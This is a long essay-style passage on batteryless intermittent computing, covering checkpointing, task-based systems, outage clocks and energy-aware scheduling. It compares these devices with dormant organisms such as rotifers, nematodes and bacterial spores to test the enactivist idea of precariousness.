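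The best-known demonstration of this method is a handheld games console powered by solar panels and the player's own button presses, described in *Battery-Free Game Boy* (de Winkel, Kortbeek and colleagues, 2020). It runs an emulator, a program that imitates the original Nintendo processor, so it can play unmodified Game Boy games. Saving the console's whole memory each time would take too long, so it tracks which patches of memory have changed since the last checkpoint and saves only those (de Winkel, 2023, *Towards Deployable Battery-Free Networked Systems*). If the power fails while a character is jumping, the jump continues when the power returns.

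According to TU Delft's *Game Boy forever! Thanks to intermittent computing*, play typically stops for less than one second in every ten if the day isn't too cloudy and the game needs a fair amount of button pressing. That is good enough for chess or Tetris, but not for every action game. The console has no sound. The designers also changed the controls so that players have to press a button repeatedly instead of holding it down, because repeated presses generate more energy.

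### A repeated write

Restoring a checkpoint returns the registers and working memory to an earlier moment but leaves in place anything the program has since written to non-volatile memory. Ransford and Lucia (2014), in *Nonvolatile Memory is a Broken Time Machine*, pointed out that a restarted program can therefore read data left by its own interrupted run. Mohapatra and colleagues (2025) give a minimal example. A program adds one to a stored 4, loses power, resumes from a point before the addition and adds one again, so the memory holds 6 instead of 5.

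Maeng, Colin and Lucia (2019), in *Alpaca*, found the same danger in an encryption program that multiplies long numbers digit by digit and keeps the carry in non-volatile memory. Multiplying 58 by 7 is enough to show it:

1. The program reads the carry, which is 0, and calculates 8 × 7 + 0 = 56.
2. It stores the new carry, 5. It is about to write 6 as the last digit of the answer when the power fails.
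3. After the restart, the program resumes from a checkpoint at the beginning of this digit. It reads the carry, which is now 5, and calculates 8 × 7 + 5 = 61. It writes 1 and stores a carry of 6.
4. The next digit gives 5 × 7 + 6 = 41, so the answer is 411.

The correct answer is 406. An uninterrupted run can never produce 411, so a programmer who tested this code on a steady power supply would not find the error. It occurs because the program reads a non-volatile value and then overwrites it between two checkpoints. A value that the program only writes is safe in this example, because the second attempt writes over the first.

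*A Simpler, Safer Programming and Execution Model for Intermittent Systems* (Lucia and Ransford, 2015) presents DINO ("Death Is Not an Option"), a system designed to prevent these errors. The programmer marks boundaries in the program, and at each one DINO saves both the volatile state and the non-volatile data at risk. Programs that had failed without DINO ran correctly with it, but took 1.8 to 2.7 times as long.

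### Programs cut into tasks

Alpaca does the same job with much less copying. The programmer divides the program into tasks, each of which ends by naming the next task. A pointer in non-volatile memory records the current task, and after a power failure the device restarts that task from the beginning. The device doesn't need to save registers or working memory, but every task must give the same result however many times the device restarts it.

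Alpaca's compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) finds every non-volatile variable that a task reads and then overwrites, and gives the task a private copy of each. In the multiplication, these variables are the carry and the position of the current digit. The permanent carry stays at 0 while the task calculates 56 and puts 5 in its private copy. When the task finishes calculating, Alpaca lists the copies to transfer, sets a non-volatile flag to show that the list is complete, copies the values to their permanent places, and moves on to the next task.

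The answer is 406 whether the power fails before or after Alpaca sets the flag. If it fails before, the permanent carry is still 0, so the restarted task gets 56 again. If it fails after, the device resumes the copying, and writing a 5 over a 5 changes nothing.

Maeng and colleagues also built a second version that backs up the old value, changes the original directly, and restores the backup after a power failure. This takes one copy per completed task instead of two. Because most tasks finish without interruption, this version was 1.53 times as fast as the first on harvested power. It was also 4 to 5.2 times as fast as three earlier systems, including DINO.

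The programmer still has to choose tasks carefully. A task that needs more energy than the capacitor holds will restart forever, which is the Sisyphean problem on a smaller scale. Restarting a task also can't undo what the device has done to its surroundings, so Alpaca suits only applications that can tolerate repeated actions, such as sending the same radio message twice.

The surroundings may also change between attempts. Maeng and colleagues describe a task that reads the temperature and switches on a heater if the reading is below zero and a cooler otherwise. Suppose the first attempt reads just below zero and records that the heater should be on, and then the power fails. The second attempt reads just above zero and records that the cooler should be on, so the record now has both on. The remedy is to take the reading in one task and act on it in the next.

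More recent systems divide the program automatically instead of leaving this to the programmer. In *BAO*, Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027) measure how much energy each part of a program uses on the target chip. An optimiser then decides where to divide the program so that every region can finish on one full charge of the capacitor, and which variables to keep in volatile memory. At each boundary the device saves whatever has changed, waits for a full charge and continues. As long as the energy estimates are not too low, the power can fail only during a wait, so the program never has to repeat anything.

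Across 13 test programs with a 10-microfarad capacitor, Bao was 10% faster than the best earlier system and stopped at 52% fewer boundaries. Kang and colleagues also ran it on a supply that replayed the ten recordings from the Mementos study at ten times their original speed. No run lost power in the middle of a region, and Bao was 1.7 times as fast as the next fastest system. The device still spent 91% of the time waiting for energy, about 8% running the program and less than 1% saving and restoring. Making checkpoints even more efficient would therefore hardly speed it up, although reducing the number of boundaries would.

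| System | Source | Where the program resumes | Running time (unprotected program = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mementos | Ransford and colleagues | Last checkpoint | 1.65 to 4.6 |
| DINO | Lucia and Ransford | Last boundary | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Alpaca | Maeng and colleagues | Start of current task | 1.55 with backups, 2.31 with private copies |
| Bao | Kang and colleagues | Last region boundary | 1.03 |

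The drop in overhead is large, even though these figures are only roughly comparable. The programs and chips differ, and the Mementos figures count clock cycles and include work lost to power failures, while those for Alpaca and Bao were measured on a steady power supply.

### Non-volatile processors

A hardware designer can also make the processor's registers non-volatile, like the memory. The processor can then stop partway through a calculation and continue from the same point when the power returns. Because it doesn't repeat any of the program, the multiplication should come out right without help from software.

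However, non-volatile memory takes more energy to use, and the device spends that extra energy constantly, not just around a power failure. Ferroelectric RAM is also slower, at 50 to 80 nanoseconds per access against about 10 for ordinary volatile memory. Lucia and colleagues note that this makes no difference on a chip that runs at 8 megahertz, where either kind of access fits into a single cycle. They also point out that even a fully non-volatile processor needs some software for restarting, because it has to set up its sensors again.

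### Measuring how long the power was off

None of these methods corrects for the internal clock resetting, so a device that should check a refrigerator every few minutes can't determine whether the next check is due. An ordinary clock chip would solve this, but it needs continuous power.

The usual substitute is something that decays at a known rate. The device charges a small separate capacitor while it has power, and the capacitor drains through a resistor during the outage. At the next start, the device measures the remaining voltage *V* and compares it with the starting voltage *V₀*:

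t = RC ln(V₀ / V)

If the resistance *R* times the capacitance *C* is 60 seconds, and the capacitor's voltage has halved, the outage lasted 60 × 0.693, or about 42 seconds. Volatile memory can also time an outage, because its cells don't all lose their contents as soon as the power fails. *Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices* (2016) describes both kinds of clock, which kept time through outages of up to 45 seconds.

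Longer outages need a larger capacitor, which takes more energy to charge. The formula also shows that the clock overestimates outages as the capacitor ages and loses capacitance. If *C* falls by half, the capacitor drains twice as fast, and a device that still uses the old value of *C* will measure a ten-minute outage as twenty minutes. The error doesn't average out because it is always in the same direction.

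Maruszewski and colleagues propose using magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny memory cells that store a bit as the direction of a magnetic layer. Designers normally want such cells to hold their state for years. These ones lose it on purpose. Before the power fails, the device sets thousands of junctions to the same state, and during the outage heat flips them at random. The average time before a junction flips is

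τ = τ₀ exp(E_b / k_B T)

where *E_b* is the energy barrier between the two states, *T* is the temperature, *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant and *τ₀* is a very short time fixed by the material. Nobody can predict when one junction will flip, but the electrical resistance of the whole array changes smoothly, and the device looks up the elapsed time in a table. Because the barrier depends on the shape and material of the junction, a longer range takes no extra energy. The temperature does affect the result, so the device has to correct for it.

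In simulations based on measurements of 21 real junctions, this clock timed outages of up to 938 seconds with an error within 10%, using 1.03 microjoules. A capacitor clock needs about 101 microjoules to time fifteen minutes. The design reverses the relation to decay that Di Paolo finds in organisms, which must work against the particular ways they fall apart. The engineers chose a part that runs down by itself, and it is useful only because nothing in the device opposes its decay.

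### Devices that keep nothing

Many batteryless devices work without saving their progress. A contactless smart card uses power from the reader to perform a calculation, such as checking the cardholder's identity. If the user takes the card away too soon, the calculation fails and the card starts from scratch next time. Before Mementos, programmers adjusted encryption programs for tags like the WISP by hand so that they finished in one uninterrupted run, often within a tenth of a second.

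The loss in these cases is small. The card loses a half-finished calculation but is otherwise unchanged and can start the calculation again. The light-powered swimming robots that Penn Engineering announced in December 2025 could lose more if they keep their programs in volatile memory. Darkness would then erase both the program and the robot's place in it, and someone would have to reprogram the robot before it could do anything. Its body would be unchanged, though, and would accept the same program or a different one.

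A device that loses its state is therefore not destroyed, and saved state can outlast the device because a checkpoint is only data. A Mementos checkpoint may be a couple of hundred bytes long. If someone copied it to an identical board with the same program, that board could in principle continue the calculation, even if the original had been destroyed. Programs on larger computers have moved between machines like this for decades. Ransford and colleagues mention Porch, a system that can suspend a program on one machine and resume it on another with a different design. Small devices are more sensitive to differences between boards, and Kang and colleagues warn that energy measurements from one board may not suit another, though this is a matter of calibration.

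### Whether the running program is what is at risk

A defender of precarious machines could reply that the running program, rather than the circuit board, may be what is precarious, since it exists only while current flows. Jonas thought that an organism keeps its form while its matter comes and goes, so it would be strange for an enactivist to identify a machine with its board. Whether the running program is precarious depends on when one run ends and another begins.

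Bao makes it look arbitrary to say that every power failure ends a run and that whatever starts afterwards is a new run with the old one's data. On that view, something does cease to exist when the energy runs out. On average, a program in the replayed-supply tests waited for energy at 23 boundaries and lost power 0.8 times. During each wait, the program did nothing and its state was already safe in non-volatile memory. The view implies that the same run continued if the voltage stayed just above the cut-off, but that a new run replaced it if the voltage dipped just below. Apart from the time it takes to boot, the next instruction, data and result are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why the dip should determine whether the run survives. By this standard, a desktop program would also cease to exist whenever somebody closed it, and batteryless devices would differ mainly in how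 often this happened.

The alternative is to count a run as continuing for as long as it resumes from where it left off. Lucia and Ransford take this view for engineering purposes, writing that "a reboot is not the end of an intermittent execution". Most people would describe the Game Boy the same way, since the player finishes the same jump in the same game. On this view, though, a power failure poses no threat if there is a good checkpoint. Two boards could also load the same checkpoint and both carry on from it, and since they would then be two runs, they can't both be identical to the original. Resuming from the right data is therefore not enough to make something the same individual without a further rule about copies.

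So the reply works best if every power failure ends a run. Even then, the run doesn't clearly meet the precariousness condition, which concerns what happens when the organisation is lost but the energy supply remains. Pressing a device's reset button in good light comes fairly close to that case. The run ends, but the processor keeps executing instructions at the same rate, starting from the first line. Only a pattern is lost, as when somebody erases the pattern in Bittorio.

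The glider in the Game of Life is a better precedent for the defender. Like a program's run, it is a pattern in a medium it doesn't maintain, and Beer and Di Paolo still count it as fragile. A program's run seems to share some of this systemic fragility. But a glider breaks up because of what happens among its cells while the rules continue to apply, whereas a power failure is more like switching off the computer running the Game of Life. Every pattern on the grid vanishes at once, whatever its organisation, and anyone who saved the grid can restore them all.

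Adaptivity means turning away from a limit as the device nears it. A device that only saves a checkpoint just before a failure does not do this. It detects that it is near the limit and acts in time, which can also look like self-preservation, but it still crosses the limit, and the checkpoint is meant to make the crossing harmless.

The standard for a successful restart also comes from outside the device. Lucia and Ransford count an interrupted run as correct if it ends in a state that some uninterrupted run could have reached. Some violations crash the program, for instance by making it write past the end of its allotted memory, but many don't. The multiplication that gives 411 finishes as smoothly as the one that gives 406, uses about the same energy, and leaves the device working equally well, so the error matters only to whoever needs the result.

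## Dormant organisms and devices that restart

A batteryless node can spend a month in a dark drawer and start again when light returns. This is a large part of the case that a power failure doesn't threaten it. Some animals can also stop and restart. A tardigrade, an eight-legged animal usually less than a millimetre long, can lose almost all its water, show no detectable metabolism for years, and start moving again when wetted. If stopping and resuming unharmed shows that the node isn't precarious, it seems to show the same about the tardigrade. Enactive philosophers can hardly accept that, because they hold that living things are precarious.

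They can't easily dismiss the tardigrade as an oddity either. Bdelloids, a large group of the microscopic animals called rotifers, can survive drying out at any stage of life. *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters* (2023) reports that more than 95% of bdelloid species live in places where the water comes and goes, such as soil, moss and temporary pools, so stopping is a normal part of life for them.

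Spores of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* survive for years without nutrients. Korza, Abini-Agbomson and colleagues (2017), in *Levels of L-malate and other low molecular weight metabolites in spores*, report that dormant *Bacillus* spores contain no ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. These findings challenge Nave's contrast between Britain's electricity control centre, which could resume work after a power cut, and a bacterium, which Nave says can't lose its energy supply without physical damage. An enactivist therefore has to give up the claim that living things are always precarious, or find a reason other than the device's ability to restart for saying that the device isn't precarious.

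### Latent life

The Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek found the first of these animals in sediment from a gutter. Nautilus' *The Animals That Exist Between Life and Death* (2025) describes how he dried the sediment and then added water. Within half an hour, at least a hundred rotifers were swimming in it. Other small creatures fell apart or collapsed as they dried, but the rotifers shrank into wrinkled ovals, which biologists now call tuns.

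In 1959 the biologist David Keilin reviewed the history of research on latent life and renamed the state "cryptobiosis", from the Greek for hidden life. His definition covers organisms that show no visible signs of life and whose metabolism has either stopped for a time or fallen too low to detect. Biologists could therefore study how organisms survive the state without first settling whether their metabolism had stopped completely. Some now use the word more narrowly. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* (2017) reserves "cryptobiosis" for a complete stop and "dormancy" for a metabolism that is low but measurable. In its broader sense, "dormancy" covers both. The difference matters for precariousness because only a metabolism that is still running, however slowly, could be maintaining the organism.

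### Revivals from permafrost

The longest known dormancy in animals comes from Siberia. In *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms*, Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues (2023) describe nematodes (roundworms) from a gopher burrow about 40 metres down in a frozen cliff beside the Kolyma River. Radiocarbon dating of plant material from the burrow gave an age of 45,839 to 47,769 years. The worms reproduce without males, and their descendants have lived in the laboratory for more than 100 generations. Only two of more than 300 permafrost samples contained living nematodes.

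*A living bdelloid rotifer from 24,000-year-old Arctic permafrost* (Shmakova, Malavin and colleagues, 2021) describes rotifers revived from a core taken 3.5 metres below the ground near the Alazeya River. The sediment was 23,960 to 24,485 years old.

In both cases the date comes from the surrounding material, so it applies to the animal only if no modern animal got in. The ground appears never to have thawed, and earlier experiments showed that even particles as small as bacteria can't move through ice. Shmakova and colleagues also searched the same piece of core for rotifer DNA. They found a fragment of one gene that was closer to the sequence from their living rotifers than to any in a large genome database, though it didn't match the living rotifers exactly. This is decent evidence against contamination, but it rests on a single fragment.

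When the researchers froze 144 of the rotifer's descendants at −15 °C for a week, the animals did not survive significantly better than modern relatives from places as different as Alaska and tropical Asia. Exceptional resistance to freezing therefore doesn't seem to explain how the ancient rotifer lasted so long. The objection doesn't depend on such great ages. Shatilovich and colleagues mention another nematode that revived after 39 years in a dried plant specimen, far longer than most sensor nodes are likely to spend in storage.

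### How a body survives drying

Water helps hold a cell's membranes in shape, and without it they can break or collapse. Some nematodes replace the water with trehalose, a sugar that sets into a glass-like solid around the cell's structures and dissolves when water returns. Rotifers make proteins that shield the membranes as the cells shrink and fold, and they don't seem to use trehalose.

These protections take time to build. Shatilovich and colleagues first kept their nematodes in very humid air, so that they dried only slightly, and trehalose levels rose by up to twenty times. To find out where the sugar came from, the researchers gave the worms radioactive acetate, which the worms built into fat. After the mild drying, much of the radioactivity was in trehalose, so the worms had apparently converted fat reserves into the protective sugar while their metabolism was still running.

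The team also tested *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode common in laboratories, in a hardy larval stage that forms when food is short. Larvae that went straight into a freezer at −80 °C without protection died at once. Larvae that had first prepared in humid air and then dried out were mostly dead after about ten days at room temperature. But prepared, dried larvae kept in the freezer showed no significant decline in survival after 480 days, and once thawed, they had about as many offspring as worms that had never dried.

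*Bacillus subtilis* rebuilds itself more thoroughly. Over several hours, a starving cell turns into a spore by packing its core with a calcium compound that displaces water, wrapping its DNA in protective proteins, and surrounding the core with a stiff layer that keeps it compressed. *Dry versus wet dormancy* (Youk, 2026) reports that water makes up about 35% of the dormant core's weight, compared with about 80% after the spore germinates, or returns to active life. Molecules in the dormant core hardly meet, so most chemistry can't proceed. A fluorescent protein that moved freely in germinated spores moved at least 10,000 times more slowly in dormant ones.

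### Whether dormant spores are still active

The objection would lose much of its force if every dormant organism were merely slow, because the organism would still be working to maintain itself. Baker's yeast seems to fit this description. Its spores stay full of water, their proteins still move, and they still make RNA and proteins, at about 5% of the normal rate according to *Molecular and Biophysical Perspectives on Dormancy Breaking* (2025). Drugs that stop RNA production kill almost all the spores, while drugs that stop ATP or protein production for a day do not. *Dormancy‐to‐death transition in yeast spores occurs due to gradual loss* (2020) links the eventual death of spores to their declining ability to express genes. Youk explains that the enzymes that make RNA dwindle over days without nutrients, and that spores with very few left can take up to about 12 hours to start germinating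 once food returns. A dormant yeast spore therefore still deteriorates and depends on some of its own activity to survive.

*Bacillus* spores are harder to explain in this way, since they have no ATP and their proteins barely move. But they do respond to their surroundings. Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta and colleagues exposed thousands of *B. subtilis* spores to a nutrient for three minutes, and about 5% germinated (*Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals*, 2022). When they repeated the exposure two hours later, about half of the remaining spores germinated, so the first exposure had changed spores that appeared inactive.

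Kikuchi and colleagues proposed that each exposure opens channels through which potassium leaks out of the spore, and that the spore germinates once its potassium falls below a threshold. The leak needs no new energy because the cell stored the potassium while forming the spore. As this predicts, 42% of mutant spores that started with less potassium germinated after the first exposure.

The team also used a fluorescent dye to track the resulting change in electrical charge, but this evidence is in doubt. In *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) removed the spores' protein coats. The bare spores still responded more strongly to a second exposure but took up almost no dye before germination was well under way, so the dye had probably been sticking to the coat. Li and colleagues add that the effect of the first exposure fades with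 time, which the potassium model can't easily explain. The model may still be right, because the results from the mutants don't depend on this dye, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first seemed.

Even if the model is right, a leak of stored potassium isn't maintenance. It would work much like the draining capacitor that some batteryless devices use as a clock, which doesn't repair anything either.

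The evidence is less clear for bacteria that dry out without forming spores. In *Transcriptional and metabolic stasis define desiccation-induced dormancy in the soil bacterium Arthrobacter*, Carini, Gomez-Buckley and colleagues (2026) dried a soil bacterium in stages over two weeks. Its RNA and small molecules changed a great deal at first, then stayed nearly constant from day 8 to day 14. In a commentary, *Surviving through a dry spell*, Cowan (2026) points out that a cell making and breaking down RNA at the same slow rate would give the same result. Cowan also notes that microbiologists generally assume cells need some energy for basic upkeep, such as DNA repair, to survive for very long periods, which is hard to reconcile with complete inactivity. Some undetected upkeep is therefore possible, but it is a weak basis for distinguishing organisms from machines, because a more sensitive instrument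 could show that there is none.

### Replies on behalf of the organism

Boden allows that metabolism might stop completely in extreme conditions such as freezing. Boden observes that we already speak of "suspended animation" and don't call an inactive spore dead if it could metabolise again in suitable conditions. This seems right about life, but it doesn't yet exclude the device, because an unpowered node can also resume its activity in suitable conditions. The spore and the node differ only if "metabolise" has the strongest of Boden's three senses. In that case, they differ in their potential for self-production, and the pause is irrelevant.

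The term "suitable conditions" also needs a limit. For a spore, they include water and nutrients. If they could also include repair by a technician, a node with a failed capacitor would have the potential to run, and so would almost any broken machine.

In *Conceptualising Suspended Life*, the sociologist Thomas Lemke (2022) argues that the idea of hidden life neglects the processes and relations involved. In an interview with Nautilus, Lemke proposed the word "limbiosis" for a state on the border between life and death, and wanted to describe that state by what is happening in it rather than by what might happen later. But if only a dry rotifer's present state counts, the rotifer becomes harder to distinguish from an unpowered circuit, since both are stable structures in which very little happens.

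Putting dormant organisms in a third category doesn't separate them from devices either. The philosopher Cody Gilmore, whom Nautilus also interviewed, denies that everything must be either alive or dead, and thinks a dried rotifer may be neither. Gilmore adds that a toaster is neither, because it was never alive. The rotifer differs from the toaster because it was once alive, but having been alive is not the same as being precarious now.

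An enactivist could answer instead that precariousness belongs only to the active state. This fits Di Paolo's definition, because a dry rotifer has almost no processes to run down. Once wet, it has many, and they depend on one another. Youk describes evidence that active cells can't escape precariousness by slowing down indefinitely. Yeast cells in the cold produce harmful oxygen compounds. If the cells grow too slowly, these compounds build up faster than the cells can make the proteins to remove them, and the cells die. To survive a long pause, a yeast cell has to enter a different state.

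If precariousness belongs only to the active state, the device should also be judged while it is running. This still distinguishes the device from the organism, because moving a running node's parts to separate benches and breaking open an active cell already gave different results. But it also means that an organism can lose its precariousness for 40,000 years and then regain it, so precariousness can't be what makes the organism the same individual throughout.

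Another answer is that organisms make themselves able to survive dormancy. The nematode turns its fat into trehalose, and the bacterium takes hours to build a spore. A device also prepares for a power failure when it saves a checkpoint, but it saves only data. Its circuits survive the outage because a factory made them from durable materials.

This contrast can only be part of the explanation, because some organisms survive a pause that people arrange for them. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos, which have no means of preparing themselves. Technicians add the protective chemicals and control the cooling, and many of the embryos later develop into healthy children. Like a circuit, a frozen embryo doesn't produce its own stability, but after thawing it builds and maintains its own body.

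### Wear and repair

An organism that is not dormant soon breaks down if it stops metabolising. A human brain suffers lasting damage within minutes of losing its oxygen supply. Surgeons generally try to transplant a donor heart within about four hours, and a kidney within about a day, even though they keep both cold to slow the damage.

Electronic memory lasts much longer. Texas Instruments rates the ferroelectric memory (FRAM) in its MSP430FR microcontrollers for 10¹⁵ writes, and for holding data without power for 100 years at 25 °C or 10 years at 85 °C. The small device with a 100-microfarad buffer loses power about 22,000 times a day. If it wrote to the same place in memory before every failure, it would reach the limit after

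10¹⁵ / (22,000 × 365) ≈ 125 million years

Other parts, such as the capacitor, would wear out long before then. A node left in a drawer avoids most of this wear, whereas an active animal dies if it stops using energy.

Dormant organisms suffer damage too. Drying breaks a rotifer's chromosomes, in some regions into many pieces. According to Nautilus, the animal starts moving five to ten minutes after rewetting and puts its DNA back together within about half an hour. Its own cells make the enzymes that repair the DNA. Rotifers that have dried out and revived tend to live longer in their active state, and to have more offspring, than rotifers that have never dried.

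*Bacillus* spores also contain a reserve of 3-phosphoglyceric acid, which *Role of Bacillus subtilis Spore Core Water Content and pH* (2023) identifies as a crucial source of ATP early in germination. Like the charge in a device's energy buffer, this reserve supplies the energy for starting up. But the bacterium goes on to make new proteins and membranes, while the device only runs its program.

A running device renews some of its data. Reading a bit of FRAM erases it, so the chip immediately writes it back. Many memories also correct occasional errors automatically. Neither process repairs the crystal that stores the bit or a worn capacitor. When those fail, somebody has to replace them or throw the device away.

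The ability to restart therefore doesn't separate organisms from devices, but the ability to repair themselves may. This difference appears only over a whole cycle of stopping and restarting, because neither a dry rotifer nor an unpowered circuit repairs itself. It is also partly a matter of degree, since organisms age and can't repair everything. A machine that made and replaced its own worn parts would be grouped with the rotifer, whether or not it could also survive a power failure.

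## Rationing energy to avoid a power failure

Even a device that restarts without errors loses time at every power failure, because it has to recharge and boot before it can sense or transmit again. Many designers therefore try to prevent power failures. Their devices measure how much energy they have left and postpone tasks that would use too much of it. Organisms also act to avoid conditions that would kill them, a capacity that enactive philosophers call adaptivity. So a device that rations its energy seems more like an organism than one that merely restarts.

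### When to send a message

The small device with a 100-microfarad buffer stops at 1.8 volts and harvests 0.1 mW. Suppose its capacitor is at 2.5 volts and it has a message to send by short-range radio, which takes 0.2 millijoules. The energy above the cut-off is

½ × 0.0001 × (2.5² − 1.8²) ≈ 0.00015 joules, or 0.15 millijoules

If the device transmits now, it will stop about three-quarters of the way through the message and then spend 3.8 seconds recharging. If it sleeps, it will harvest the missing 0.05 millijoules in about half a second and can then send the whole message. The decision rule takes a few lines:

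```
measure V
available = ½ × C × (V² − V_off²)
if available ≥ cost of task + margin: run the task
otherwise: sleep briefly, then measure again
```

The capacitance *C* and the cut-off voltage *V_off* stay the same from one decision to the next, so a programmer can convert the rule into a voltage threshold in advance:

V = √(1.8² + 2 × 0.0002 / 0.0001) ≈ 2.69 volts

A safety margin of 10% raises this to 2.76 volts but doesn't protect the device from an ageing capacitor. If the capacitance falls by half, even a full charge provides only 0.19 millijoules. The device would repeatedly switch on at 3.3 volts, transmit, lose power and recharge, because the rule would still be based on the old capacitance.

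A device can have a separate voltage threshold for each kind of work. Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Battery-free Sensing Communication via Wake-up Radios*, describes a node with a main radio and a wake-up radio, a receiver that uses a few microwatts to listen for other nodes. Five voltage levels divide the capacitor's charge into portions. The top two portions each power one attempt to contact another node, and the third powers a full exchange over the main radio. Below that, the node saves its state and sleeps until the voltage reaches the cut-off. A failed attempt leaves more charge than a completed exchange, so the node can soon try again. Liu presents the voltage-sensing circuit as a specification and has not measured it end to end on the prototype.

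Waiting for energy can also make a device miss a deadline. Jahanbazi, Ashraf and López (2025), in *MDP-based Energy-aware Task Scheduling for Battery-less IoT*, modelled a device that must take a reading, process it and transmit the result within a fixed period. They proved that the best long-run policy in this model is a set of voltage thresholds that depend on how far the device has got in the period. The basic model treats the energy harvested in each interval as independent of the last, which is unrealistic for sunlight, but they extended the method to correlated supplies under stricter conditions. In simulations, the method completed more reports and had fewer power failures than two simpler schedulers, especially when energy was scarce.

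### Changing the size of the buffer

A larger capacitor doesn't change the share of time a device runs if the harvest is steady and no energy is lost, but it does if the harvest varies. Williams and Hicks (2024), in *Energy-adaptive Buffering for Efficient, Responsive, and Persistent Batteryless Systems*, simulated a solar device using light recorded by a pedestrian. With a 1-millifarad capacitor, the device started more than eight times sooner than with a 300-millifarad one, but it ran for only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for the larger capacitor. Most of the energy came in short spikes, which filled the small capacitor and forced the device to burn off the surplus as heat. At night, the device ran for 5.7% of the time with the small capacitor and never started with the large one.

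Capybara, a power system from 2018, gives a device several capacitors of different sizes. As Williams and Hicks describe it, the programmer specifies which to use at each point in the program. A small capacitor lets the device respond quickly and suits work that uses little power or can stop halfway, while a large one suits tasks that need a lot of energy and have to finish in one go. With an extra bank of about 15,000 microfarads, for example, the small device could send the waste bin's radio message, but each recharge at 0.1 mW would take nearly ten minutes.

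Williams and Hicks object that programmers have to guess how much energy each capacitor will need, and that unused capacitors leak charge. Their circuit, REACT, starts with a small capacitor and connects others when it is nearly full. As the voltage falls, REACT reconnects these extra capacitors end to end, which adds their voltages. Two equal capacitors that have run down to 1.8 volts each give 3.6 volts when joined this way. By the time the pair has fallen to 1.8 volts, each capacitor is at 0.9 volts, and the device has used three-quarters of the energy that would otherwise have been left unused. On average, REACT gave programs 39% more of the harvested energy than a fixed buffer that started equally quickly, and 19% more than a fixed buffer of the same capacity.

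### Choosing between tasks

A device with several jobs has to choose which to do first. Systems such as Alpaca run tasks in a set order, so a task that needs more energy than the device can gather holds up every task after it. *InK* (Yıldırım, Majid and colleagues, 2018) replaces this order with a kernel, the core of an operating system, that responds to events. Events include the capacitor reaching a certain level, a timer running out and a signal from a sensor. The programmer gives each job a priority and chooses which events start it. In one example, the device transmits when energy is plentiful, classifies movements when its accelerometer detects motion, and measures the temperature every five seconds. InK runs the next task of the highest-priority job that is ready, and the processor sleeps if no job is ready.

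InK was up to 14 times more responsive to events than earlier systems, but it always finishes the current task before switching to a more urgent one. This helps keep memory consistent, but Sliper and colleagues point out that it also makes reaction times long and unpredictable.

### When the cost of a task is unknown

The decision rule requires an estimate of how much energy a task will use, and for radio messages this can change by the minute. Song and colleagues found that sending a packet took 0.14 microjoules when the signal was strong and 534 microjoules when it was weak. Their mobile tag compares the latest signal strength with a running average. It sends more packets per burst as the signal improves and fewer as it worsens, eventually storing them in non-volatile memory until conditions improve. In one example, the tag waits for a stronger signal and sends three packets with the energy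 that one would have taken earlier. In simulations based on recorded signals and power supplies, it delivered up to 5.16 times as much data as a tag that used only the current signal strength.

In *Managing Task Execution for Unknown Workloads in Batteryless IoT*, Nasser, Moura and colleagues (2026) compared schedulers that start with no information about how much energy a task uses. Their simulated node wakes every 30 seconds, measures the temperature, its capacitor's voltage and the incoming current, and either sends a LoRa message or goes back to sleep. Signal strength and message length vary, and by the study's formulas a transmission can use from about 3 millijoules to 3.5 joules. The study's smallest capacitor (0.5 farads) has about 6.8 joules available when full, so a single message can use half of it. The sunlight data came from Hveragerði in Iceland, and the final test covered 45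 days.

The study compared four main methods:

- **Fixed threshold.** The node transmits whenever its voltage is above a set level. The researchers tried 1.9 volts, 3.45 volts, and the best level for each capacitor.
- **AsTAR.** This older method keeps the voltage near a target by changing the number of transmissions per day. If the voltage is too low and still falling, AsTAR halves the number. If it is too low but rising, AsTAR adds one.
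- **Approximated prediction.** The node works out how heavy a load the last transmission was from the drop in voltage, and uses this to predict the voltage after the next one. It transmits only if the prediction is safely above the cut-off. If a prediction turns out to be badly wrong, it recalculates the load.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A small neural network makes the decision after a million steps of simulated practice. During practice it gains points for successful transmissions and for sleeping when a transmission would have caused a power failure. It loses points for power failures and for sleeping when it could safely have transmitted.

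Nasser and colleagues also included an "oracle" that had advance information about whether the next transmission would cause a power failure, and transmitted whenever it wouldn't. Approximated prediction sent almost as many messages as the oracle, more than a thousand a day with capacitors of about 1.5 farads or more, but both had frequent power failures. The oracle never sent a message that would shut the node down immediately, but it could leave so little energy that routine measurements and leakage shut the node down later.

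Avoiding power failures altogether required more caution. One version of the neural network, trained to minimise time spent off, had no power failures with capacitors of 2 farads or more. The fixed threshold of 3.45 volts, which required no learning, also prevented failures from 1 farad upwards, but it missed many chances to transmit. AsTAR sent the fewest messages but spread them out best. With capacitors larger than 2.5 farads, it typically cut the longest daily gap between messages from about eight hours to about one, because it saved energy for the night. Above 5.5 farads, a simple threshold worked well enough that the more elaborate methods were hardly worth the added complexity. These results come from simulations, and the researchers have yet to test the methods on physical devices.

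### Checking the rule against the definition of adaptivity

Di Paolo introduced adaptivity because self-production alone doesn't explain why an organism would avoid danger. A self-producing system could last for a while simply because nothing disturbed it. An organism, by contrast, can respond to a situation as better or worse while it can still recover.

Di Paolo defines adaptivity as an ability that a system has "in some circumstances" to control both its own states and how it interacts with its surroundings. When those states are close enough to the limits of the system's viability, this regulation must have two results:

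1. The system distinguishes tendencies that will bring its states nearer to the limits from tendencies that will take them further away, and acts on them accordingly.
2. It changes tendencies that approach the limits into ones that don't, or at least moves them in that direction, so that its future states don't reach the limits while still heading outwards.

The phrase "in some circumstances" means that the device doesn't have to avoid a power failure every time. No rationing rule can prevent one in the dark. Even if the device slept on as little current as the node in Nasser and colleagues' simulation, its voltage would fall from 2.5 volts to the cut-off in a couple of minutes.

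The device regulates its state, since the rule affects the capacitor's voltage. It regulates its relation to the environment less clearly. It controls how fast it uses energy and, to a small extent, how much its panel yields, but it can't search for light as some robots can. Song and colleagues' tag does a little more, because it times its transmissions according to the signal around it.

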